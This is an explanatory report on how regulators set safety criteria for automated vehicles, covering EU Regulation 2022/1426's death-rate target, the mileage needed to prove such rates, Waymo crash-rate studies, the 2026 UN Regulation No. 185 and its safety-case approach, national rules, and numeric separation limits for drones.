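*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* governs the approval of automated driving systems (ADS) in vehicles that need no driver, such as robotaxis, shuttles on fixed routes and cars that park themselves. Manufacturers must define *acceptance criteria*, the levels of risk or performance that a system has to meet before release. A footnote gives 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death per ten million hours, as an example of an overall criterion.

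Accident statistics usually give rates per mile, not per hour, so any comparison with human drivers depends on the speed assumed. The US rate has stayed between about 1.1 and 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles since 2014, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). At an average of 30 mph (48 km/h), that is 3.3 to 4.2 deaths per ten million hours, three to four times the European figure. The Commission based its figure on European accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars, so the figure does not necessarily require vehicles to be three times as safe as today's.

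| Average speed | Deaths per 100 million miles at 10⁻⁷ per hour |
|---|---|
| 10 mph (16 km/h) | 1.0 |
| 30 mph (48 km/h) | 0.33 |
| 60 mph (97 km/h) | 0.17 |

An hourly limit allows slower vehicles more deaths per mile. A shuttle that averages 10 mph could meet the limit and still kill almost as many people per mile as American drivers do.

Neither kind of rate caps the total number of deaths. At exactly 10⁻⁷ per hour, a fleet of 10,000 vehicles that each drive ten hours a day would kill someone about every 100 days.

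### The legal force of the figure

The regulation is binding in every EU member state, but the Commission wrote only that the rate in its footnote "could be considered". Manufacturers may use another measure if they can show that the measure leads to no unreasonable risk. *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024) calls the footnote only one example. Under the paper's voluntary guidance, a manufacturer may count deaths per kilometer or per trip instead. The manufacturer also chooses which existing transport services to compare its vehicle with, and must justify the link between the data and the criterion.

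The binding rule requires the manufacturer to show that its system does not increase the risk to occupants or other road users compared with manually driven vehicles, both overall and in each scenario that matters for safety. A system exactly as dangerous as human drivers would therefore pass.

The second comparison needs far more data than the first. If cut-ins account for one percent of road deaths, an overall limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour allows 10⁻⁹ per hour for cut-ins, and no manufacturer can measure a rate that low before it sells a vehicle.

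The consolidated version of 24 March 2026 leaves the footnote unchanged. It incorporates the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), which mainly adds requirements for automated valet parking. The parking system may drive no faster than 30 km/h and must avoid all collisions with anyone or anything in its path, a requirement the Commission could set because the speeds are so low.

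### How many hours prove a rate

Suppose a fleet drives *n* hours without a death. If deaths occur independently and at a constant rate *r* per hour, the probability of such a clean record is e^(−rn). It falls to 5 percent when

r = ln 20 ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n.

A higher rate would have produced a clean record less than 5 percent of the time, so statisticians call 3/*n* the 95 percent upper bound. To show that the rate is below 10⁻⁷, a manufacturer needs about 30 million hours without a death, or 900 million miles at 30 mph. Any death during the test makes it longer:

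| Deaths during the test | Hours needed | Miles at 30 mph |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 million | 0.9 billion |
| 1 | 47 million | 1.4 billion |
| 2 | 63 million | 1.9 billion |

These numbers are far beyond any test program. For most driverless vehicles, the EU's small-series scheme limits registrations to 1,500 per type per year. If 1,500 vehicles each drove ten hours a day, they would take five and a half years to reach 30 million hours.

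The test can also fail systems that meet the limit. A car that exactly met it would have only a 5 percent chance of completing 30 million hours without a death. A car twice as safe would pass 22 percent of the time, and one ten times as safe would pass 74 percent of the time. A manufacturer that wanted to be fairly sure of passing would have to build a car far safer than the regulator asked for.

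Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, the inventors of responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS), used this kind of argument to reject mileage as proof of safety. They put the human rate at 10⁻⁶ deaths per hour and assumed that society would accept machines only at 10⁻⁹, a figure inspired by air bags and aviation standards. That is one death per billion hours, or per 30 billion miles at 30 mph. Even 30 billion miles without a death would be too few for 95 percent confidence, because a car exactly at the limit would have a 37 percent chance of driving that far without one. Under the 3/*n* rule, the car would have to drive 90 billion miles without a death.

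The required mileage is this large mostly because of the target chosen. By the same method, showing that a system matches the paper's rate for human drivers takes 30 million miles, or 90 million for 95 percent confidence. One company has already driven more than that.

Their point about software is harder to answer. They argue that the count of miles must restart after every change, because changing a single line of planning code could introduce a new kind of failure. Taken literally, this would make every fleet's record worthless after each software update. A small change leaves most of a car's behavior as it was, so the old miles must count for something, but the formula can't determine how much.

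Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also reject using simulation to supply the missing miles. A new version of the software might confuse human drivers by doing something odd, and a simulator that was accurate for the old version may not model their confusion. The European Commission accepts simulation if the manufacturer shows that it matches physical tests, but does not let it replace the required physical tests.

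### What the largest fleet shows

The robotaxi company Waymo publishes its mileage and crashes online in *Safety Impact*. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. At 30 mph, that is about nine million hours, less than a third of the hours the EU's figure would require. The total at the end of 2025 was 170.7 million miles, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). At the pace of the first half of 2026, the fleet would reach 900 million miles in about three more years and 30 billion in about 150.

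Waymo acknowledges that its cars haven't driven enough miles to produce a statistically significant result on deaths. Researchers therefore compare injuries and airbag deployments, which are far more common. Like near-misses, these may be an unreliable guide to deaths, because the share of injury crashes that kill someone may differ between automated cars and human drivers.

The latest peer-reviewed comparison is Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues' *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), part of Waymo's own research. It covers 56.7 million miles through January 2025. The human benchmark comes from police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles on surface streets in the same areas. The researchers gave more weight to the neighborhoods where Waymo drives most and adjusted for the roughly 32 percent of injury crashes that go unreported.

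Waymo's cars were in 79 percent fewer injury crashes than the benchmark, a figure the company repeated in *Waymos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (Claims Journal, 2026). The largest reduction was at intersections, where they had 96 percent fewer injury crashes between vehicles (95 percent confidence interval, 87 to 99 percent).

Waymo's newer figures, through June 2026, show 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, and 95 percent fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death. The second figure is based on about three crashes, compared with an expected 58. With so few crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85 to 99 percent, even if the estimate for human drivers is exactly right.

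In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) released an independent check as a preprint, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). It compared crash rates over 50 million driverless Waymo miles and 222 billion human-driven miles in the same urban areas from 2021 to 2024. Until June 2025, companies had to report even trivial contacts to the federal government, while people often don't report real crashes. The researchers therefore read every incident description and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They counted 64 such crashes for Waymo, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 per million for human drivers.

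The table shows both sets of results as differences from human drivers. The two sources define some crash types slightly differently.

| Crash type | Waymo: injury crashes, to June 2026 | Teoh and colleagues: reportable crashes, to 2024 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| All | −82% | −68% (−75 to −60) |
| Intersection or angle | −96% | −61% (−74 to −41) |
| Rear-end | −48% | −70% (−81 to −53) |
| Single vehicle | −97% | −85% (−94 to −60) |
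| Pedestrian | −93% | −76% (−97 to +69) |
| Motorcyclist | −82% | −60% (−94 to +181) |
| Cyclist | −86% | +19% (−62 to +269) |

The evidence that these cars crash less often overall than human drivers is strong, since two teams found it with different methods. The evidence for particular groups is much weaker. The cyclist result from Teoh and colleagues is based on three crashes and is compatible with either a large reduction or a large increase. The absence of deaths in their Waymo data also proves little. Human drivers would be expected to have about 1.1 fatal crashes in 50 million miles, so a fleet with the same rate would have had a one-in-three chance of having none.

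### Which humans to compare with

Waymo's estimated safety benefit depends heavily on the human benchmark. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues calculated 1.27. Waymo's benchmark gives more weight to the dense areas where its cars drive and adds unreported crashes. Teoh and colleagues used reported crashes from the whole urban area. They also excluded very minor injury crashes from Waymo's count. The resulting reductions in injury crashes are 90 percent by Waymo's method and 76 percent by theirs.

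The reduction is large either way, but a regulator can't assume the same for every company. If a law required a car to be "as safe as a human driver" without specifying which data to use, the permitted rate could vary by a factor of five.

For crashes of all severities, Teoh and colleagues found a reduction of only 35 percent in San Francisco, compared with 76 percent in Phoenix. Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo Surpasses the Way Too Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) says the difference between the cities may come from inconsistent reporting to police. Its title also implies a more basic objection, that average human driving is too low a standard.

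Teoh and colleagues similarly argue that the human figures include drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, so beating those figures doesn't make a car "safe". Regulation No. 157 uses a competent and careful driver, a stricter standard than the average driver. Waymo replies that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so researchers can't calculate that group's crash rate.

Insurance data can partly test this objection. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* summarizes a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 92 percent fewer injury claims than for human drivers overall. The reduction was still 90 percent when Waymo was compared only with drivers of the newest cars, which have modern safety equipment. Differences in safety equipment therefore explain little of Waymo's advantage, but the comparison doesn't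 show how much drunk driving explains, because some drivers of newer cars are also drunk.

### A late verdict

Teoh and colleagues published their results 19 months after their study period ended. By then Waymo's fleet had driven more than five times the distance they studied, with newer software and in more places. They warn that the results may not apply to other companies or to cities Waymo enters later. They also consider their method unsustainable, because three people can't keep reading every crash report as fleets grow.

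IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) quotes its president, David Harkey, as calling the cars safer "on a limited scale", but the institute also wants better federal monitoring, partly because no national rule requires companies to report their mileage. Without mileage, the researchers couldn't turn the 41 reportable crashes they found for Cruise's driverless cars into a rate. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the need for mileage by comparing the mix of crash types across all driverless operators. But that mix can't show whether a company's cars crash too often, which regulators must know to apply an outcome target.

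Waymo decides whether new software is ready by testing each version against acceptance criteria and setting out the evidence in a *safety case*, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe. The crash record, which combines all versions, is a later check on that process. This is a sensible division of work, but it means that Waymo has to justify each release with something other than the measured rate of harm.

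### Single acts and unequal risks

Regulators can't use a rate to judge whether a car behaved acceptably on a particular occasion. US investigators are examining a crash in which a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old in a school zone and caused minor injuries. Even if the fleet injures far fewer children than human drivers do, the investigators need to know whether this car was going too fast. Public trust also depends on single events. According to Teoh and colleagues, two notorious crashes were enough to shut down Uber's and Cruise's driverless programs.

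An overall rate can also hide a shift of risk from one group to another. Suppose human drivers would have killed 80 vehicle occupants and 20 pedestrians over some distance, and an automated fleet kills 20 occupants and 40 pedestrians. Total deaths fall by 40 percent while pedestrian deaths double. Empty cars also lower the number of injuries without any improvement in driving, and about half of the Waymo cars in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted had nobody inside. This reduction in injuries is real, but more robotaxi traffic could shrink or even reverse it.

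The European Commission's regulation therefore also contains behavioral thresholds. One is a version of the cut-in formula from Regulation No. 157. At a closing speed of 30 km/h, an ordinary driverless vehicle must avoid a collision if the time to collision (TTC) is above 0.94 s. The limit is 1.9 s for a shuttle with standing passengers. The formula assumes that the shuttle brakes at only 2.4 m/s² for another vehicle, because harder braking could throw people to the floor. The same shuttle must brake at 6 m/s² for a pedestrian or cyclist. The Commission decided that standing passengers should bear the risk of a fall to protect a pedestrian or cyclist, but not to prevent a collision with another vehicle.

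## The 2026 UN rules: from pass marks to safety cases

The EU's cut-in formula needed a separate braking value for shuttles with standing passengers. A regulation for every kind of automated vehicle on every kind of road would need many such values. On 24 June 2026, WP.29 adopted a regulation with roughly that scope, UN Regulation No. 185, and left most such choices to the manufacturer. The manufacturer must write a safety case for its system and persuade an assessor to accept it, rather than rely mainly on fixed tests.

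The regulation covers cars, buses, trucks and some small four-wheeled vehicles with an automated driving system (ADS). It applies to systems that can call on a person in the driver's seat and systems that drive with nobody on board. WP.29 also adopted a parallel text, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, for countries outside the UN's type-approval system, and amended about 90 older regulations. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, the amendments keep the older rules applicable to vehicles without traditional driver controls.

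### How the two texts take effect

The texts fall under two treaties. Under a 1958 agreement, a manufacturer whose vehicle is approved in one member country can sell it in the others without further checks. More than half of the agreement's 62 parties voted on Regulation No. 185, all in favor, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. A 1998 agreement includes the United States, Canada and China, but its members don't recognize one another's approvals. Thirteen countries voted for the global technical regulation under that agreement.

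A global technical regulation is not binding by itself. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each party should start a process to adopt some or all of the text into national law. A party that decides it can't do so must tell WP.29 why in writing.

A treaty notice from the United Nations (2026) suggests that Regulation No. 185 will enter into force around 30 January 2027, unless more than a fifth of the parties object. The Secretary-General notified them of the draft on 30 July 2026, and they have six months to respond. With 62 parties, 13 objections would stop it. A country that objects isn't bound even if the regulation passes, and a country that agrees can still choose to apply it later. News reports differed on the timing. CTV News quoted the secretary of GRVA, WP.29's working party on automated vehicles, who also expected entry into force in January 2027, while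 UN News expected it in roughly one month.

The notice went out about five weeks after the vote, so the reported month may refer to the beginning of the objection period.

### What a manufacturer must show

Like Regulation No. 157, the new rules contain general duties. In comments to NHTSA, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the United States, quotes the draft global text as requiring that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause collisions". The system must also follow traffic rules, react properly to emergency vehicles and avoid disrupting traffic unreasonably. The manufacturer must provide several kinds of evidence that the system does all this.

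Some of the evidence concerns the company, which must run a *safety management system*, the policies, responsibilities and procedures for finding and controlling risks throughout the product's life. An authority audits how the company assesses risks, manages suppliers and trains staff. This audit can easily become a paperwork check. A July 2026 proposal for the official guidance, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, removed an expectation that companies actively develop competence through structured training. The new wording focuses on whether companies have training plans and maintain them.

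For each automated feature, the company writes a safety case that describes the system and its operational design domain (ODD), explains the safety concept, and sets out claims, arguments and evidence. The company might claim, for example, that the system handles motorway cut-ins at least as well as a careful driver. To argue for this, it would divide the claim into smaller ones: the sensors detect the other car in time, the automated car brakes hard enough, and it doesn't brake for cars that stay in their lane. Sensor logs, simulations and track tests would support each one. The engineers still need numbers for gaps, delays and braking rates, but they choose these themselves and must defend them.

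An independent person must review the safety case, although the Alliance notes that the draft didn't specify whether that person may work for the manufacturer. An outside body then assesses the case. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that this body is the type-approval authority under Regulation No. 185 and varies by country under the global text.

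Much of the evidence will come from simulation, because no company can stage enough dangerous situations on a track. The manufacturer must therefore show that its simulator is credible. The Alliance calls these requirements "extremely prescriptive" and objects that some cover the qualifications of individual employees. But there is good reason to be strict, since de Gelder and Op den Camp found that simplified simulations can produce false passes.

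Track tests and drives on public roads complete the manufacturer's evidence. Under the global text, each country may decide whether to run its own confirmatory tests, and the draft didn't precisely define the test scenarios. This makes it harder for a manufacturer to tune a car to the test, but two countries may test the same car differently.

After the vehicle goes on sale, the manufacturer must monitor it, promptly notify authorities of critical events, and periodically report on wider trends. Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organization, supports this in its comments to NHTSA but also wants companies to report mileage. The Alliance thinks the draft's reporting criteria would capture trivial events. One criterion is whether anyone needed medical attention, which the Alliance thinks could include someone who gets a bandage from a pharmacy. Another is whether the vehicle had to be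 towed, which can happen to an automated car after minor sensor damage.

### Why the drafters relied less on pass marks

A Japanese official who co-chairs the drafting group told WP.29 in March 2026 that the drafts rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria" (session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). The report includes no reasons for this, but regulators and others have offered several.

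Most obviously, the new rules must cover a wider range of situations. Regulation No. 157 needed only a handful of numeric requirements because it allows automated driving only on roads without pedestrians, cyclists or oncoming traffic. A robotaxi in a city encounters all three, along with double-parked vans and police officers directing traffic. In the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), the safety researcher Siddartha Khastgir welcomes the new rules as "technology neutral and use-case agnostic", meaning that one text can cover very different vehicles and services.

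The drafters still needed some lists, such as an annex describing the behavior of pedestrians, cyclists and animals that a system may encounter. In May 2026, an expert from the organization Sentient Futures proposed counting animals as road users, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). Other experts asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects, and the group postponed a decision.

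Detailed tests also become outdated. A US government notice in the Federal Register (2026) criticizes many federal vehicle standards for specifying test inputs and hardware designs that suited the technology of the 1970s or 1980s. Automated cars change much faster, because manufacturers update their software after sale. A test result strictly applies only to the version tested, whereas a safety management system still governs later versions. For this reason, Consumer Reports welcomes the requirement for such a system.

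One reason is that nobody knows the right numbers. In January 2025, in a passage that the Alliance quotes, NHTSA wrote that the data, methods and metrics for ADS performance standards "do not yet exist". The comparison of driving metrics by Singh and colleagues supports this view. But this gap also weakens safety cases, because if experts can't agree how to measure careful driving, an assessor has no agreed way to judge a manufacturer's claim that its car drives carefully.

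### A careful driver of the manufacturer's choosing

The new rules keep Regulation No. 157's central standard that an ADS must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, but they give much less help in deciding what such a driver would do. The draft guidance, as summarized in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, treats this driver as a "general concept and technology-neutral comparator". Manufacturers should explain how they define and apply the concept, and take national differences into account. They may use one method or combine several, and the guidance gives none of them preference.

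It gives two groups of examples. With a *reference-driver approach*, a manufacturer compares its system with a model of a driver, such as those in Annex 3 of Regulation No. 157. With a *behavior-based approach*, the manufacturer looks at conduct. For instance, it might list what careful drivers do near a stopped school bus and show that its car does the same.

The choice of method can decide whether a crash counts as preventable. In the earlier example of a cut-in at 1 m/s, the limit was a gap of 8.7 m with the formula in Regulation No. 157, and 10.1 m or about 4.5 m with the simulated drivers in Annex 3. Under the new guidance, a manufacturer could base its argument on any of these methods. An assessor could reject the choice as too lenient, but couldn't justify the rejection by citing an official ranking of methods.

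Data on real drivers present the same problem. The guidance calls for selecting, processing and interpreting the data appropriately, but careful teams can still reach very different results, as they did when estimating human crash rates in San Francisco.

One argument for this freedom is that careful driving in Stockholm in January differs from careful driving in Mumbai, and a single simulated driver would fit neither well. The obligation to explain also reveals the manufacturer's assumptions, at least to the assessor. An authority that reads many safety cases may learn which methods are reliable and start to require them. But assessors will have little to compare the first few applications with.

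The guidance will probably also arrive after Regulation No. 185 takes effect. GRVA sent it to WP.29 for discussion in November 2026 and possible adoption in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026). If nothing changes, the regulation will take effect about two months before then. Even if the guidance arrived sooner, it couldn't impose a stricter definition of careful driving, because it is meant to explain the rules without adding obligations.

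### The numbers that remain

Some numbers did survive. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes final amendments to the global text, which GRVA adopted in revised form in May 2026. They include these two values:

- A deceleration of 4 m/s² in the annex entries on *fallback*, the maneuver that brings the vehicle to a safer state when the system can't continue.
- A recording interval for camera images from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after it.

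Regulation No. 157 uses the same 4 m/s² as the target limit for its minimum risk maneuver. At that rate, a car stops from 60 km/h in about 35 m. The recording interval applies to the evidence rather than the driving. A car travels 97 m in seven seconds at 50 km/h, so investigators should be able to see how most city crashes developed.

The draft global text also replaces some numbers with words. Regulation No. 157 requires at least two signs of attention within 30 seconds from a person who may have to take over. Under the draft, the test is instead whether that person is "awake" and "correctly seated", and the Alliance complains that neither term is defined clearly enough. The Alliance takes "correctly seated" to mean not reclined and not too far from the controls, but a company might read it differently. In October 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport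 Safety Council were still proposing changes to clarify when a person is "suitably engaged" to take over.

Time to collision (TTC) may return as a *safety performance indicator*, a measure that a company or authority could track while vehicles are in service. In October 2026, the European Commission presented a study of possible indicators, using 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from the SHRP2 recordings. The study scored each measure by how well it separated crashes from normal driving, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. TTC scored 0.832 and the distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883.

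A score of 0.832 means that if researchers picked one crash and one stretch of normal driving at random, the normal driving would have the more dangerous TTC about one time in six. Because normal driving is much more common than crashes, most alarms based on TTC would be false. TTC could still show that a fleet had started to drive closer to other vehicles after a software update, but it is a poor basis for judging a single maneuver.

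A new working group is due to start the second phase of drafting in The Hague on 7 December 2026. Its topics include such leading indicators, and it must deliver its proposals by January 2029.

### Who can judge a safety case

In February 2026, carmakers and consumer advocates both told NHTSA that the comparison with a careful driver lacks objective criteria. The Alliance points out that the draft doesn't define how many scenarios are "sufficient" or how likely an event must be to count as reasonably foreseeable, so a manufacturer can't tell when it has tested enough. Consumer Reports fears that safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations", with the manufacturer alone deciding whether its car is safe.

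Consumer Reports therefore wants independent assessment, by NHTSA or by outside experts. It also cites its December 2024 survey of 2,130 US adults, in which 59 percent strongly supported a "vision test" to show that an automated vehicle detects and responds to others as well as a human driver does. Such a test would be a pass mark of the kind the new rules mostly avoid.

The Alliance supports the global text but opposes approval before sale in the United States. It argues that no jurisdiction has the technical capacity to assess safety cases as thoroughly as the text calls for. Its members would benefit from lighter review, but the concern is reasonable, because assessors would need to understand machine learning, simulation, statistics and traffic behavior well enough to find flaws in the work of much larger engineering teams. As an interim standard, the Alliance prefers "absence of unreasonable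 risk", a phrase already in US vehicle law. This would fit the American system better, but it would be no easier to measure than the careful driver standard.

Weak assessment matters most under the 1958 Agreement, because approval by one authority opens the markets of dozens of countries. A braking test should give nearly the same result in any laboratory, but assessors can honestly disagree about the same safety case, so a manufacturer has an incentive to look for a lenient assessor. In January 2026, Switzerland asked whether the paragraph on the competencies of approval authorities also applied to authorities that receive vehicles approved elsewhere. Britain's representative answered that it applied only to the authority granting the approval.

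The regulation's text also needs correcting. In September 2026, Britain submitted a list of mismatches between the requirements and the provisions for assessing them, including requirements with no specific assessment method and provisions that correspond to no requirement. Britain asked whether to align the assessment chapter with the requirements, simplify it or remove it.

Newer technology could make the arguments in a safety case harder to check. In October 2026, Japan raised the problem of *end-to-end* systems, which use a single AI model for the whole driving task, from interpreting sensor data to deciding what to do. Japan noted that people have limited insight into how such a model reaches a decision, and that its behavior can be difficult to reproduce after an accident. A track test works equally well on any system because it measures only what the car does. But a safety case requires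 engineers to explain why the car will also behave well in untested situations, which is difficult if they can't explain the model's decisions.

However, fixed tests also have gaps. The cut-in formula in Regulation No. 157 doesn't apply when the other driver cuts in and then brakes. A good safety case would have to cover that situation, and an alert assessor would ask about it if it were missing. The regulators could also keep both methods. Regulation No. 157 remains available for motorway systems, and in September 2026 GRVA adopted amendments to the regulation's provisions on safety management systems, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

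GRVA's chair, Richard Damm, told reporters after the vote that the regulation "is not a compromise on safety". The motoring federation FIA was more cautious. Its *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) calls the rules the beginning of an evolving framework, not a "definitive validation of this technology".

### China, Britain and the United States

China, Britain and the United States all supported the new UN texts, but their own rules differ considerably. This was the position in early December 2026:

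| Country | Main instrument for ADS | Status |
|---|---|---|
| China | Mandatory standard GB 44721:2026 | Applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types from July 2028 |
| Britain | Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Passed; the government set a target of late 2027 for full implementation |
| United States | Voluntary federal guidance | NHTSA is collecting comments until July 2027 |

China published its standard on 30 July 2026, five weeks after the WP.29 vote. It covers cars, buses and trucks, whether or not a person must be ready to take over. China's representative had told GRVA in January that the national rules followed the draft global text but added more detailed provisions. According to GlobalAutoRegs, one of these requires the system to perform a minimum risk maneuver if the person doesn't respond to a request to take over, and to be capable of changing lanes as part of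 it. Regulation No. 157 has a similar requirement for systems that exceed 60 km/h. Detailed provisions like this make it easier to compare manufacturers, but the authorities will have to revise them as the technology changes.

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, a vehicle must be able to drive itself safely and legally before the government may authorize it as self-driving. To help judge what is safe, ministers must publish a statement of safety principles. The principles must aim for authorized vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and for road safety in Britain to be better with these vehicles than without them.

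The second aim concerns overall harm, which a comparison with a single driver can't measure. Robotaxis might drive slightly better than careful people and still cause more injuries in total if they drew passengers away from trains and added a lot of traffic. The Act doesn't set a numeric limit for either aim. Britain is a party to the 1958 Agreement, and Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation*, expects the UN rules to help bring automated vehicles to British roads.

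The United States voted for the global text but has no binding federal standard for how an ADS drives. The text fits awkwardly into the US system, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles against objective standards, because a safety case isn't an objective measurement of a vehicle. The Alliance suggests that NHTSA put any safety case requirement into a separate regulation on documentation. For now, NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety management systems, safety cases and the behavior a system must master. It has also withdrawn AV STEP, a proposed voluntary program for evaluating automated vehicles.

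Traditional numeric standards still apply to the vehicle itself. NHTSA has proposed changing its brake standard so that cars without manual driving controls would no longer need a brake pedal. As Crowell's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* explains, these cars would still have to meet the existing limits on stopping distance.

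## Numeric limits on aircraft, robots and trading software

US flight rules require pilots to stay "well clear" of other aircraft but give no distance, because a pilot can look out of the window and judge. A drone has nobody on board to do that, so before large drones could fly among crewed aircraft, engineers had to turn "well clear" into numbers that a computer can check. Factory robots that work near people needed similar limits on distance and force. Financial regulators instead limited how much share-trading software can do before anyone notices a mistake.

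### How far is "well clear"?

Edwards (2011) proposed treating well clear as the boundary at which the risk of collision first becomes unacceptable, which researchers can estimate by simulating encounters. A US research panel coordinated studies by NASA, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and the Air Force Research Laboratory. It then agreed on a definition with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and RTCA, a body that writes aviation equipment standards. As Thipphavong, Cone and Lee (2017), in *Ensuring Interoperability between UAS Detect-and-Avoid and Manned Aircraft Collision Avoidance*, explain, a drone is no longer well clear when three conditions hold at once:

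- The two aircraft are less than 450 ft (137 m) apart in height.
- If both keep their course and speed, they will pass within 4,000 ft (1,219 m) of each other horizontally.
- A time measure called *modified tau* is 35 s or less.

Plain tau is aviation's name for time to collision (TTC). As on the road, it gives no warning when two aircraft are close together but closing slowly, even though one of them could suddenly turn. Modified tau comes from TCAS, the collision avoidance system on board many crewed aircraft, and adds a minimum distance:

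modified tau = (r² − D²) ÷ (r × c)

Here *r* is the horizontal distance between the aircraft, *c* is their closing speed and *D* is 4,000 ft. Modified tau is zero when the aircraft are within *D* of each other, however slowly they are closing. The table compares the distance at which modified tau reaches 35 s with the distance at which plain TTC does.

| Closing speed | Plain TTC of 35 s | Modified tau of 35 s |
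|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 175 m | 1,310 m |
| 50 m/s | 1,750 m | 2,376 m |
| 100 m/s | 3,500 m | 3,883 m |
| 150 m/s | 5,250 m | 5,519 m |

The formula works almost like a fixed distance limit at low closing speeds and almost like a time-to-collision (TTC) limit at high ones. UN Regulation No. 157 uses two separate rules to do the same, one on following distance and one on cut-ins.

### Where the numbers came from

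The 4,000 ft and 35 s limits depend partly on TCAS, which orders pilots to climb or descend when modified tau falls to a threshold of 15 to 35 s that varies with altitude. Drones that came close enough to trigger these orders would disrupt crewed flights, so the panel made the well-clear zone large enough to contain nearly all the situations in which TCAS would react.

That reason disappears for *non-cooperative* aircraft, which have no working transponder and which TCAS can't detect. Chen, Gill and colleagues, in *Defining Well Clear Separation for Unmanned Aircraft Systems Operating with Non-cooperative Aircraft*, tested four smaller zones, all with the same 450 ft height limit:

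| Horizontal limit | Modified tau | Collision risk without avoidance |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 ft | 15 s | 5% |
| 2,200 ft | none | 5% |
| 1,500 ft | 15 s | 7% |
| 2,500 ft | 25 s | 3.5–4% |

The figures in the last column are lower for larger zones, so they make sense only as the share of zone entries that go on to become near-collisions. On that reading, under the preferred limits, one violation in twenty would end in a near-collision if nobody reacted. Chen and colleagues instead describe the column as the chance that two aircraft would enter the zone if neither had an avoidance system.

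The researchers simulated a million encounters for small, slow drones and another million for a mix that included larger ones. The drones flew routes from planned missions such as aerial mapping, and the other aircraft flew random paths based on radar records of real flights. A simulated remote pilot took 5 s to understand an alert, 11 s to get approval from air traffic control if there was time, and 3 s to enter the command. At a closing speed of 100 m/s, the aircraft get 1.9 km closer in those 19 s, which is why the limits are so much larger than those for road vehicles.

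To score each zone, the team counted near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft pass within 500 ft (152 m) horizontally and 100 ft (30 m) vertically. The *risk ratio* is the number of these with the avoidance system divided by the number without it, so a system that prevented nine in ten would have a ratio of 0.1. With perfect sensors, all four zones and the original one had similarly low ratios. The time limit required the drone to track other aircraft from farther away without reducing the risk, so RTCA's committee chose 2,200 ft (671 m) horizontally and 450 ft vertically, with no time limit.

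Sensors affected the risk more than the choice of zone did. A radar that covered only 110° to either side of straight ahead raised the risk ratio about fivefold, because it missed faster aircraft approaching from behind. For the slowest drones, the ratio was 0.15 with that radar, and an earlier study that included sensor errors found 0.22. When the team cut the detection range to 2 nautical miles (3.7 km), the largest zones did worst, because the drone sometimes detected the other aircraft only once it was already inside the zone.

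The FAA's current equipment orders took effect on 26 February 2026, according to Unmanned Airspace's *FAA releases TSOs for detect and avoid and air-to-air radar systems*. They set minimum performance for avoidance systems and radars whose makers want FAA approval, and refer to the 2025 revision of RTCA's standard. A draft of the radar order, FAA's *Air-to-Air Radar (ATAR) for Traffic Surveillance* (2025), keeps separate well-clear definitions for cooperative and non-cooperative aircraft. For most radar classes, it allows 25 s between the first reliable detection and the start of the maneuver. A drone at 110 knots and a light aircraft at 170 knots flying toward each other would close 3.6 km in that time.

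According to a summary in the standards catalog GlobalSpec, some members of the committee that wrote the standard worried that they had no formal safety analysis to guide their work and no overall performance target from which to derive the detailed requirements. The FAA later set up a panel to analyze the risks.

### Small drones and the right of way

A delivery drone can't carry a large radar or keep half a kilometer away from everything. AOPA's *Safe separation defined* reports that in 2017 the research panel proposed a smaller zone for small drones, 2,000 ft (610 m) horizontally and 250 ft (76 m) vertically. *DAA for an Autonomous Delivery Drone* (Callari, Kamon and colleagues at Amazon Prime Air, 2026) explains that such drones reliably detect aircraft only at less than a kilometer, which leaves them seconds to decide, and that obstacles and other drones' routes limit their swerves to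 a few tens of meters. A swerve that small can prevent a crash but can't restore a separation of 610 m.

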